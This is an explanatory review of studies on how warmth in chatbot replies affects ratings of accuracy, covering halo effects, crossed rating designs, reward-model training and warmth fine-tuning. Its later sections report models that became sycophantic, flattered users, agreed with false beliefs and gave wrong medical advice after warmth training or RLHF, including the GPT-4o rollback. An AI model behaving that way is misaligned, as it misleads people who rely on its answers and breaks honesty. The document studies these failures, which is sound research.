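In the German study, physicians flagged 16 of GPT-4's 100 answers as potentially harmful. They gave these answers lower scores than the other 84 for correctness (3.84 against 4.62) and usefulness (3.93 against 4.59). Patients rated the flagged answers as highly as the rest for empathy and usefulness. Most of the problems were too much treatment, too little treatment or poor explanation, and spotting them took specialist knowledge, such as the fact that gallstones larger than 3 cm are more likely to lead to cancer.

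The study by Armbruster and colleagues gives only limited support to its conclusion that patients can't recognise dangerous advice, because nobody asked the patients to look for errors. They said whether an answer would have helped them, and someone could say yes because the answer was clear and told them what to do. The physicians also disagreed with each other. For 15 of the 16 answers, only one of the three specialists saw a potential harm.

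In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked lay people directly about validity. Their three experiments had about 300 participants and used answers by doctors on a telemedicine site and by GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT. Four physicians had sorted GPT-3's answers into high and low accuracy. According to the 2024 preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, 96 of the participants rated answers without being told anything about the source.

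| | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the answer was valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. They rated the high-accuracy answers slightly higher still, so they may have had some sense of which answers were better. But 87% is a very high pass rate for answers that physicians had doubts about.

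The study didn't measure empathy, so it can't show that a warm tone hid the errors. GPT-3's answers were about as short as the doctors', at 40 to 47 words on average, and no more positive in tone, but they were easier to understand. One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described how a chest tube treats it. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but that "this is not guaranteed". A reader unfamiliar with the condition could easily find GPT-3's answer sensible and cautious.

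An answer was labeled "low accuracy" even if three physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it "yes", so the label didn't always mean the answer was wrong. The physicians also knew that AI had written the answers. When six other physicians judged GPT-3's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the trust that Shekar and colleagues call excessive may therefore have been reasonable.

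Lay people may be better or worse at catching mistakes in newer models' responses. Cornelisse and colleagues used only clinicians as raters, so their study doesn't show which. If newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, the ones that remain may be more like the gallstone example, which few patients could catch.

### Why a lay accuracy rating measures plausibility

Someone without medical training can judge a medical answer only by how it reads and whether it fits what they already believe. They can notice when it contradicts itself, ignores part of the question or recommends something they know is dangerous, but otherwise they have to go by whether it sounds right. A rater who believes that antibiotics cure flu will sincerely mark a reply that recommends amoxicillin for flu as accurate.

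A plausibility rating is still useful if the researcher calls it that. It shows which answers people are likely to act on, and the most dangerous answers are the ones lay readers find convincing but pharmacists know are wrong. A researcher could ask "How believable is this answer?" instead of "How accurate is it?", then compare the scores with a pharmacist's. Asking readers what they would do next may show even more. A reply about flu has failed if parents who read it say they would give the amoxicillin, even if they rate the reply highly.

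Raters with medical training don't always score accuracy reliably, and they can agree more about empathy. In *Accuracy and empathy of AI-based conversational chatbots* (Shehab, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026), eight dental specialists rated three chatbots' answers to 14 questions about jaw disorders. The intraclass correlation between their scores was 0.62 for empathy but below 0.4 for factual accuracy. The specialists came from four fields, had no practice session and worked without reference answers. Research on some of the treatments, such as Botox, is contradictory. Most of the accuracy scores were high, which lowers the correlation.

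Accuracy raters should therefore know the specific subject and work from an answer key or a current guideline. They should list each error and how much harm it could do, so that a second expert can check their ratings. Where the evidence is unsettled, the key should be marked to show this, and raters should give credit to answers that acknowledge it.

The empathy score has to come from patients, preferably those who received the responses, because these experts can't supply it for them. In Bai and colleagues' study, oncologists rated GPT-4 as more empathetic than the doctors on treatment decisions, but patients rated the doctors as more empathetic.

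### What an overall score hides

Many studies and companies ask for one score for "quality" or "helpfulness". Suppose raters work it out, without realising it, as a weighted average:

overall score = w × empathy + (1 − w) × accuracy

The weight w is how much a rater cares about empathy, from 0 to 1. Three replies to the mother whose daughter has the flu might score like this:

| Reply | Empathy | Accuracy | Overall if w = 0.3 | Overall if w = 0.7 |
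|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and wrong | 5 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Blunt and correct | 1 | 5 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Warm and correct | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

A rater who cares mostly about accuracy scores the blunt reply higher than the wrong one, and a rater who cares mostly about empathy does the reverse. A rater who weights them equally gives both replies a 3. Real raters are less consistent than this, and lay raters would be scoring plausibility instead of accuracy, but someone who sees only the overall score can't tell which qualities a rater considered or how much each one counted.

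The same problem affects comparisons between two versions of a chatbot. If w is 0.5, a new version that gains one point for empathy and none for accuracy scores half a point higher overall. So does a version that gains two points for empathy and loses one for accuracy. The developer would see the same improvement in both cases, although the second version gives less accurate medical advice.

Reporting the two scores separately solves this, but a clinic still has to choose a chatbot. Averaging the scores would let a high empathy score offset a dangerous mistake. It is safer to have a pharmacist or doctor check the answers first, reject any version of the chatbot that makes unsafe mistakes, and compare only the remaining versions on empathy.

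## Separating warmth from correctness when one colours the other

Raters may not judge empathy and accuracy separately even when they score them separately. Because of the halo effect, a rater who likes a reply's tone may also find its facts more believable.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, filmed two interviews with the same college instructor, who acted warm in one and cold in the other. Each of 118 students watched one interview. Those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, and those who saw the cold version found them irritating. His mannerisms may have differed between the interviews, but his accent presumably didn't. Students who saw the cold version said that disliking him hadn't affected these ratings, so asking raters whether a reply's tone swayed them is unlikely to reveal a halo effect.

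The effect can also extend to judgements of ability. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, researchers told some students that a lecturer was warm and others that he was cold. Students who expected a warm person judged him a more effective teacher.

With AI responses, the effect could make warm text seem more correct, or competent text seem more caring. If the mother whose daughter has the flu reads a clear explanation of how antibiotics work, she may feel that the writer made an effort to help her, even if the explanation contains no words of sympathy.

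### Why a correlation can't show which happened

Ratings of empathy and accuracy would rise and fall together if either influenced the other, but also if some writers were better at both. A doctor who spends ten minutes replying to a worried mother will probably check the facts and also acknowledge her worry, while one typing between appointments may do neither. Even raters who judged each quality perfectly would then give correlated scores. The correlation that Ayers and colleagues found between quality and empathy scores is therefore not evidence of a halo effect.

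Researchers can try to adjust statistically for real differences in quality between texts, but the result depends heavily on how they do it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined the scores that trained people and LLMs gave to different traits of student essays. The human raters' scores for different traits had correlations of 0.54 to 0.74, mostly because good essays tend to be good in several ways. After a statistical model removed the essays' estimated quality, the remaining correlations were 0.00 to 0.26. When the model was fitted to the human and LLM scores together, the remaining human correlations were higher, at 0.36 to 0.59. It is more reliable to deliberately change either the warmth or the correctness of a response and see whether ratings of the other change.

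### Varying a chatbot's warmth and competence

In the chatbot experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, raising either warmth or competence from minimal to medium also raised ratings of the other. The table shows each increase in points on the seven-point scale.

| Participants' rating | Increase from competence | Increase from warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| Warmth | 1.12 | 1.75 |
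| Cognitive empathy | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Affective empathy | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Trust | 1.97 | 0.54 |

In this study, competence raised perceived cognitive empathy about as much as warmth did. Competence also affected ratings of warmth more than warmth affected ratings of competence. The competence instructions raised perceived warmth 45% as much as perceived competence, while the warmth instructions raised perceived competence only 25% as much as perceived warmth.

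In the half of the study that varied empathy, raising cognitive empathy from minimal to medium added 0.53 points to trust and 0.74 to perceived competence. Affective empathy had no detectable effect on either. But the instructions for affective empathy raised participants' ratings of it by only 0.56 points, so a chatbot that expressed shared feeling more strongly might have had an effect.

The results for warmth and competence come from only 58 people. Trust is also different from accuracy, and nobody checked whether participants trusted the chatbot more when its answers were correct.

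The results also don't prove a halo effect, because the instructions changed what the chatbot wrote. A chatbot told to show minimal competence might misunderstand a question about a breakup, and a participant could reasonably find that cold. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, found that asking for one style often changes others. They told eight models to be friendly in everyday conversation, and an LLM judge found six of them less professional as a result. For one Llama model, the judge picked the friendly reply over the neutral one as more professional in only 37.6% of 500 comparisons. The judge's choices may also reflect a halo effect, but the friendly replies probably did differ in more than friendliness.

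### How assertive wording hid factual errors

An older experiment, reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), tested judgements of factual errors directly but varied assertiveness instead of warmth. Language models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. Hidden instructions told them to sound authoritative or cautious, and a baseline version had no such instruction. Crowdworkers marked whether each output contained a factual error, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The results exclude outputs in which the model refused the task.

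| Style of output | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers thought the cautious outputs had the most errors, whereas the researchers found the fewest errors in them. The instructions had asked crowdworkers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, so telling people to look things up wasn't enough to make their error judgements accurate.

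The researchers' sample was small. Their percentages are consistent with 14 errors in 57 assertive outputs and 6 in 48 cautious ones, so the true error rates may be closer than they look. The researchers also knew what they were testing and could easily recognise an assertive output, which may have biased their judgments. Still, neither problem is likely to explain why crowdworkers found errors in only 2.2% of the assertive outputs.

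The wording may not fully explain the difference. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which gave crowdworkers less to check. Errors in the assertive outputs may also have been harder to spot.

In another part of the study, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some outputs that answered a different request from the one on the screen. An off-topic answer can be true, and the crowdworkers were told to judge facts separately from relevance, but they still marked these outputs as having more factual errors. A bad general impression seems to have affected their judgement of the facts.

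### A worked example of a crossed design

To separate tone from correctness, a researcher can write four versions of each reply: warm and right, neutral and right, warm and wrong, and neutral and wrong. Each rater sees one version and scores its accuracy from 1 to 5. These average scores are invented:

| | Right | Wrong | Gap between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 4.4 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Neutral | 4.2 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
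| Added by warmth | 0.2 | 0.5 | |

Warmth raises perceived accuracy in both columns, although it changes no facts. It raises the ratings of wrong replies more, so the gap between right and wrong replies shrinks from 0.8 points to 0.5. If warmth had added 0.35 points to both, raters would still have overrated the accuracy of warm replies, but they would have distinguished right from wrong as well as before.

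The shrinking gap takes many more ratings to establish than the overall effect of warmth. Suppose scores for each version vary with a standard deviation of 1, and *n* different people rate each version. Then:

standard error of the average effect of warmth = 1 ÷ √n

standard error of the change in the gap = 2 ÷ √n

With 100 people per version, the average effect is 0.35 with a standard error of 0.1, which is a clear result. The change in the gap is 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2, which could easily be chance. Halving that standard error would take about 400 people per version, or 1,600 in total. The replies should also cover many questions, because an effect found with only one may come from its wording.

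The rating scale can also shrink the gap between scores for right and wrong replies. A rater who gives a neutral, correct reply the top score of 5 can't score a warm version higher, but can still raise the score of a wrong reply if it is warm. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing raters a right and a wrong reply in the same tone and asking which is more accurate. If raters choose correctly less often when both replies are warm than when both are neutral, the limit of the scale can't be the reason. But seeing two contradictory replies may prompt raters to look for errors they would otherwise have missed.

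The choice of error also matters. If the mother gave a high rating to a warm reply that recommended amoxicillin, the researcher couldn't tell whether she liked the tone or the agreement with her own view. An error about something she has no opinion on, such as how long her daughter will be infectious, would avoid this problem.

A separate group can rate the same four versions for empathy to test whether correctness affects those ratings. It does if raters find the correct replies more caring than wrong ones in the same tone. The test works only if raters can tell which replies are correct, so doctors might show an effect that parents don't.

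### What recent experiments found

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a design close to this one. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. For each question, people saw a chatbot's answer and could search the web before choosing their own. The chatbot was wrong on about half of the questions. Some people saw neutrally worded answers, and the others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!"

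Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would choose the chatbot's answer, whether it was wrong (2.05 times, p = 0.030) or right (1.93 times, p = 0.057). Because the two effects are almost the same size, the data fit a general increase in agreement better than a loss of the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Yazan and colleagues instead conclude that warmth increases overreliance, since only the result for wrong answers was statistically significant.

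The experiment also measured agreement rather than perceived accuracy, and people may choose an answer they only half believe. After seeing the chatbot's answer to each question, people reported how difficult they thought the question was for it, and the analysis adjusted for these ratings. If warmth made the chatbot seem more capable, this adjustment would have removed part of warmth's effect on agreement.

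Other experiments suggest that warmth can make a chatbot less convincing. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people read experts' advice about the budget for an invented flood barrier, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. Every version of the assistant used the same arguments. Adding greetings, praise and emojis made it less persuasive unless it also tailored its explanations to the person's work or hobbies. Neither side had the right answer, so the study can't show how warmth affects people's ability to spot errors.

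Flattery may also make people suspicious. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) reports an experiment in which 224 people trusted a complimentary chatbot less when it changed its position to suit them, but trusted a neutral chatbot more when it did the same. A researcher who tested only the complimentary version might conclude that people trust any chatbot less when it changes its position to suit them.

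A style that one group of readers finds respectful may also make the advice seem weaker to another group. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India compared two medical chatbots, Max and Verity. Participants found Max's short, directive answers more like a doctor's. Verity offered patients options and refused to prescribe medication, which made it seem less credible and less useful. Participants with more education were more likely to prefer Verity.

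Correctness can matter more than style when people recognise an error. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people about 15 chatbot answers to medical questions. Trust was about two points lower on a seven-point scale for inaccurate answers, while whether the tone was confident or tentative made little difference. But 36% accepted an inaccurate answer about a headache with disturbed vision. The researchers didn't test every combination of tone and accuracy, so they couldn't separate the two effects. They also judged accuracy themselves, without a clinician.

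None of these studies had people rate the accuracy of right and wrong answers written in both a warm and a neutral tone. They do show that warmth's effect on belief varies, so a researcher can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount from every warm reply's accuracy score.

### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest safeguard is to have different people rate each quality. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a text-generation contest that did this. Crowdworkers rated how natural a text sounded without seeing the information it was supposed to convey. In a separate task, crowdworkers saw that information and rated overall quality. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, reports that separate tasks make ratings of different qualities less correlated but cost more.

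A rater who scores only accuracy still reads the sympathetic words, so a stronger safeguard is to give a pharmacist just a plain list of the reply's claims, such as "amoxicillin doesn't act on influenza". Somebody has to write that list and keep the reply's expressions of doubt, because "this may help" and "this will help" are different claims.

Asking one person for both scores is cheaper, but answering one question can affect the answer to the other. Hosking and colleagues found that overall quality scores followed specific errors more closely among raters who had just checked for those errors. LLM judges have a similar problem. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that when a model gave several scores in one response, the earlier scores influenced the later ones too much. Asking for each score in a separate prompt prevents this but takes more requests.

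An answer key also helps protect accuracy ratings from a halo effect. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated correct answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine an average of 3.77 for accuracy, and incorrect ones 3.62. When they learned which answers were wrong, their trust in those answers fell by 1.42 points. People cared about accuracy but could barely detect it on their own, much like participants in the study by Shekar and colleagues. But an expert has to write the key, and a rater who follows it too strictly may mark down a reply for a true statement the expert left out.

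For experiments on tone, the replies also need to match in content and length, as the pairs in Shi and colleagues' study roughly did. Cho and colleagues controlled length by having a model answer each message five times without style instructions and using the average word count as a target for every version. But a warm reply uses some of its words for sympathy, so it has less room for information than a neutral reply of the same length, and is usually longer than one with the same information. One solution is to pad the neutral reply with harmless sentences, such as a restatement of the question, though raters may find these irritating.

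Matching isn't possible when researchers compare chatbots as people use them. A model trained to be warm, for example, may also make more mistakes than the original. Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, statistically adjusts its rankings for length and formatting. *Sentiment Control* added adjustments for the number of emojis and how positive the text sounds. These adjustments are easy to make, but Arena acknowledges that they can't rule out hidden causes. A detailed explanation may also be longer because it is better, in which case adjusting for length would take away credit it deserves.

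*Style Over Substance* (2023) recommends a separate ranking for each quality, but this is less convenient for a buyer who wants one winner, and the rankings may conflict. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found that the version of a chatbot that best resisted pressure to change correct answers was also the one users found least respectful and least satisfying.

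## Using warmth ratings to train or select models

Naveed and Fain's most reliable chatbot was the one users liked least, so training a model on those users' approval would probably make it less reliable. Biased ratings in a study mislead its readers, but when such ratings are used in training, they change the model's behavior toward whatever the raters reward.

### How preferences become a training signal

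Developers often use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes two or more replies to the same message, and raters choose the one they prefer. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each reply a number, the reward, so that:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(reward of B − reward of A))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with each reward equal to the logarithm of a strength. The chatbot then writes many new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot's writing from changing too much.

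Raters don't have to explain their choices, so the reward can include anything that sways them. Suppose lay raters compare pairs of medical replies that are otherwise alike. They prefer the one that agrees with the user 60% of the time, but the correct one only 55% of the time, because few of them can spot the error. Agreement adds ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40), or 0.41, to the reward, and correctness adds ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or 0.20. The mother whose daughter has the flu is wrong about amoxicillin, so no reply can both agree with her and be correct. If the two effects add up, the reward for agreeing with her is about 0.2 higher than the reward for correcting her, which means raters would choose the reply that agrees 55% of the time.

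Training can turn this slight preference into a strong habit. In the standard version of the method, the best possible result for the chatbot is:

new odds between two replies = old odds × e^(difference in reward ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the chatbot was equally likely to agree with the mother or correct her before training, it would agree almost nine times out of ten afterward.

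In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed real preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic reply to a correct one. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a paper on the limits of training on human feedback, suggests that sycophancy may be helpfulness taken to an extreme, because a model that assumes the user is right seems more helpful.

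In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users.

People don't always reward warmth, though. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) examined more than 400,000 examples from datasets of preferences and everyday use, and found that people tended to prefer replies that sounded less human, even though human-sounding replies were warmer. Some participants in a smaller study felt that pleasantries such as "happy to help" made answers longer and less informative. A model may therefore learn to drop pleasantries if it is trained on requests for code, but to add them if it is trained on messages about breakups.

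### How people rate advice that takes their side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts about personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. All the posts had received the verdict that the writer was in the wrong, but on average the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

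The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined being in such a conflict and read a reply that either defended their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. The table shows how the sycophantic version changed participants' answers on seven-point scales.

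| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the advice | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Belief that they were in the right | 2.04 points higher | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. Its replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may be why participants felt less need to apologise. The published version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people.

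Asking recipients instead of crowdworkers doesn't solve the problem, because recipients, like the participants who discussed their own conflicts, are poor judges of whether a reply was right to take their side. However, nobody had checked who was at fault in those participants' conflicts, and some may have had nothing to apologise for. The evidence that sycophantic advice was bad is stronger for the imagined conflicts, where Reddit voters had at least read the same story and disagreed with the advice.

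### Five models trained to sound warmer

Preference ratings reflect warmth, but also agreement, length and everything else that raters like. Ibrahim and colleagues isolated warmth by training models on rewritten text instead of ratings. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 responses as if a close, supportive friend had written them, with instructions to keep the facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o.

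The researchers tested the original and warm versions on 500 trivia questions, 500 about common falsehoods, 500 from medical examinations and 125 about conspiracy theories. They asked each question in several forms. In some, the user expressed a feeling, described a relationship with the chatbot or said how much the answer mattered. In half of the forms, the user also stated a false belief about the answer. GPT-4o marked the answers, and on a sample its marks matched those of two of the researchers 90% and 86% of the time.

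| Condition | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average effect of warmth training | 7.4 |
| User expresses an emotion | 8.9 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User expresses admiration for the chatbot | 5.2 |
| User states a false belief | 11.0 |
| User states a false belief and expresses an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tasks. Warmth training raised them by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. In their summary of the study, Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of asking whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models call the claim a hoax, but a warm model replied that it was "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

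The warm models made about 7 points more errors when the user stated no belief and 11 points more when the user stated a false one, so sycophancy accounts for roughly 4 of the 11 points.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so they hadn't simply lost their knowledge. The one exception was Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their responses were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 points to 7.0. A developer who checked a friendlier version on these standard tests would probably have released it.

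To test whether any fine-tuning would have had this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, direct responses. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Asking for warmth in the instructions instead of training for it had smaller and less consistent effects.

### Why the average is below the headline range

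The summary of the *Nature* article says that warm models made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors, although the average increase was 7.4 points. The article doesn't explain the range, which probably comes from individual results like those in the earlier preprint, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. The preprint has a table covering 90 combinations of model, added context and belief.

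In that table, the increase in errors ranges from 0.25 points for Llama-8B on plain questions to 27.5 points for Qwen-32B when a sad user stated a false belief. About a third of the increases are 10 points or more, nearly all of them from Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B. GPT-4o's increases are about 2 to 8 points. The headline range therefore describes the worst combinations, and 7.4 points is a better guide to the average effect of warmth training.

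The university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), gives percentage-point increases as "per cent more mistakes", which is a different measure. If a model's error rate rises from 10% to 17.4%, it rises by 7.4 percentage points, but the model makes 74% more mistakes. In relative terms, the average increase across the four tasks was 60%.

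### Training without a change of tone

Shi and colleagues argue that the conversations used for training caused much of the drop in accuracy, whatever their tone. Fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks that differ from its new training data, a difference researchers call distribution shift. Here the model was trained on long, varied conversations with ChatGPT, which have little in common with the single factual questions used to test it.

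To test this, Shi and colleagues built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source. They took two copies of each of three models and fine-tuned one on the original responses and the other on warm rewrites. The table shows how many percentage points each score changed after fine-tuning.

| | Llama, original responses | Llama, warm | Qwen, original responses | Qwen, warm | DeepSeek, original responses | DeepSeek, warm |
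|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| Trivia | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| Medical examination | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| School mathematics | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |

In the first three rows, which use the same question sets as the *Nature* study, the models lost an average of 6.3 points after training on the original responses and 5.9 after training on the warm ones. The warm versions of Llama and Qwen did slightly worse overall on these three tests than the versions trained on the original responses, while the warm version of DeepSeek did much better.

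Shi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the tests, again with warm responses. Average scores on the same three tests fell by only 0.6 points. The better-matched data may explain the smaller drop, but so may the shorter training, which ran for about 150 steps instead of 500. The researchers didn't train a version on matched data without the warm tone, so the effect of tone in this experiment is also uncertain.

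Warmth training on the matched data did lower honesty scores on one test, MASK, by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. MASK uses prompts that pressure a model to say something false, such as a request for an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax, and checks whether the model contradicts what it otherwise states as true. In another version of the data, the tone depended on the task, with warm responses for emotional support and firm ones for correcting mistakes. Models trained on that version scored 7 to 29 points higher on honesty than the uniformly warm ones. Both versions used the same user messages, so conversation topics can't explain the gap.

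### What each control rules out

The cold models in the *Nature* study show that fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't always reduce accuracy. Style clearly matters, because the cold and warm versions had the same user messages but very different results. However, the cold responses differed from the warm ones in more than warmth. According to the preprint, the researchers made them by reducing the warm rewrites to concise, direct information. Training on such answers could have made the models better at factual questions and hidden any loss of accuracy caused by the conversations. Llama-70B did become 4 to 8 points more accurate than the original after cold training.

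Shi and colleagues trained models on the original responses and found that the conversations can cause a drop in performance without any change of tone. A drop between an original model and its warm version therefore may not be due entirely to warmth. This doesn't show that warmth is harmless, because the rewriting may also have improved some poor original responses, which would offset harm from warmth. Distribution shift may also have done more damage in their experiment than in the *Nature* study, because they used only models with about 8 billion parameters, nearly ten times as many conversations, and twice the learning rate that the *Nature* study used for its open models.

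Distribution shift also can't easily explain why sadness made such a difference. In the preprint, Llama-8B lost 0.25 points on plain questions after warmth training and 13 points when the user was sad. A model that had become worse at factual questions in general should have lost about as much on both. Shi and colleagues tested emotional messages, but not on the models they had trained on the original responses.

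Shi and colleagues' experiments with instructions provide further evidence that tone matters, because the models weren't retrained and so distribution shift can't explain the results. When GPT-4o-mini was given the warm instructions from the *Nature* study, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%, though part of this drop may come from the marking, which required an exact match and could penalise a chatty answer. Llama's score on multiple-choice medical questions fell from 55% to 43%, but its mathematics score rose from 39% to 65%. Shi and colleagues think the long, detailed instructions may have helped Llama organise its reasoning.

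Warmth probably reduces accuracy in some conditions, and the conversations used for training probably account for part of the accuracy loss in the *Nature* study. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train the same models, with the same settings, on original, neutrally rewritten, cold and warm responses. They would then need to test every version on messages that express sadness and false beliefs, where the *Nature* study found the largest losses.

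### When empathy is the reward

Neither of those training methods used ratings as a reward. Shi and colleagues also ran a small experiment that did, though the ratings came from an LLM judge. Qwen2.5-7B wrote eight replies to each emotional message. The judge scored how well each reply understood the user, expressed warmth and met the user's unspoken needs, and training favoured higher-scoring replies.

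The model's empathy score on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, but its trivia score fell from 35% to 29% and its honesty score from 26% to 20%. Its scores in mathematics and on common falsehoods didn't change, and its medical exam score rose by 2 points.

The reward had included a smaller term for general quality, for which the judge considered accuracy without a reference answer. This term didn't prevent the loss of factual recall, perhaps because a judge without a reference answer has to rely on plausibility, as lay raters do.

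This was a single run with one model. The drop in trivia scores amounts to about 30 of 500 questions. The drop in honesty amounts to 7 or 8 of 125, which could easily be chance. The experiment also lacks the kind of control that Shi and colleagues found missing from the *Nature* study. Without a second run that rewarded something other than empathy, we can't tell whether the empathy reward or the extra training made the model forget facts.

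None of their methods reduced sycophancy much. They asked models about philosophy, politics and research on language technology after a user had stated an opinion. With the best instructions, GPT-4o-mini still chose the user's opinion 89% of the time and Llama 77%. All the fine-tuned models did so more than 90% of the time, including those trained to use a firm tone when correcting people. Most of these questions have no agreed answer, so the percentages aren't comparable with the errors in the *Nature* study. The results still suggest that changing a model's tone is a poor way to stop it agreeing with users.

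### What the warmth metric measures

Ibrahim and colleagues tracked warmth during training with an automatic score called SocioT Warmth, which Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky had introduced. It uses GPT-2, an old and small language model, to estimate how likely a text is after phrases such as "My friend said" and after phrases such as "The stranger said":

SocioT Warmth = log(probability of the text after a warm speaker ÷ probability of the text after a cold speaker)

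The warm speakers are a friend, lover, mentor and idol, and the cold ones are a stranger, enemy, examiner and dictator. The score uses only the first 300 characters of a text. As a check, four students labelled texts as warm or cold, and the texts they called warm scored higher on average.

In the human rating study by Shi and colleagues, SocioT Warmth picked the reply that people had rated more empathic only 31% of the time. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the score must have been consistently favouring something else. The 31% is an average of two very different results:

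| Comparison | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Empathetic reply against a colder reply of similar length | 51% |
| Empathetic reply against a short neutral reply | 12% |

Shi and colleagues suspect that the metric gives higher scores to short texts. In a small test with invented replies, "Just OK." scored 0.187, while a sympathetic reply of three clauses scored 0.091. That would explain why the metric nearly always scored the short neutral replies higher. When the lengths were similar, the metric did no better than guessing, but GPT-4o did little better on the same pairs.

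The metric's bias toward short texts probably had much less effect on the *Nature* study than on the one-sentence replies in the other study. It could matter because the warm models' responses were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but the metric uses only the first 300 characters, so most of the texts it compared would have been the same length.

The metric also isn't meant to measure empathy. Texts with high scores tend to have more personal pronouns, especially "you", and a more positive tone. The preprint's title described the models as "warm and empathetic", but the title of the *Nature* article mentions only warmth, which is closer to what the metric measures.

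Other measures also support the main finding. Human raters in Ibrahim and colleagues' study found the fine-tuned models' responses warmer than the originals'. Shi and colleagues compared each original model with its warm and task-dependent versions on six other automatic measures of empathy, and the warm version scored highest in 17 of 18 comparisons. Training on warm rewrites therefore seems to make responses warmer and probably more empathic, even if SocioT Warmth is a poor way to choose between two replies.

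### Choosing a model on both qualities

A developer can protect accuracy during training as well as afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's responses. Simply adding the two rewards would let warmth make up for a wrong answer. It is safer to check each reply against a reference answer and give it credit for empathy only if it passes. The reply that recommends amoxicillin would then get no reward, however kind it was.

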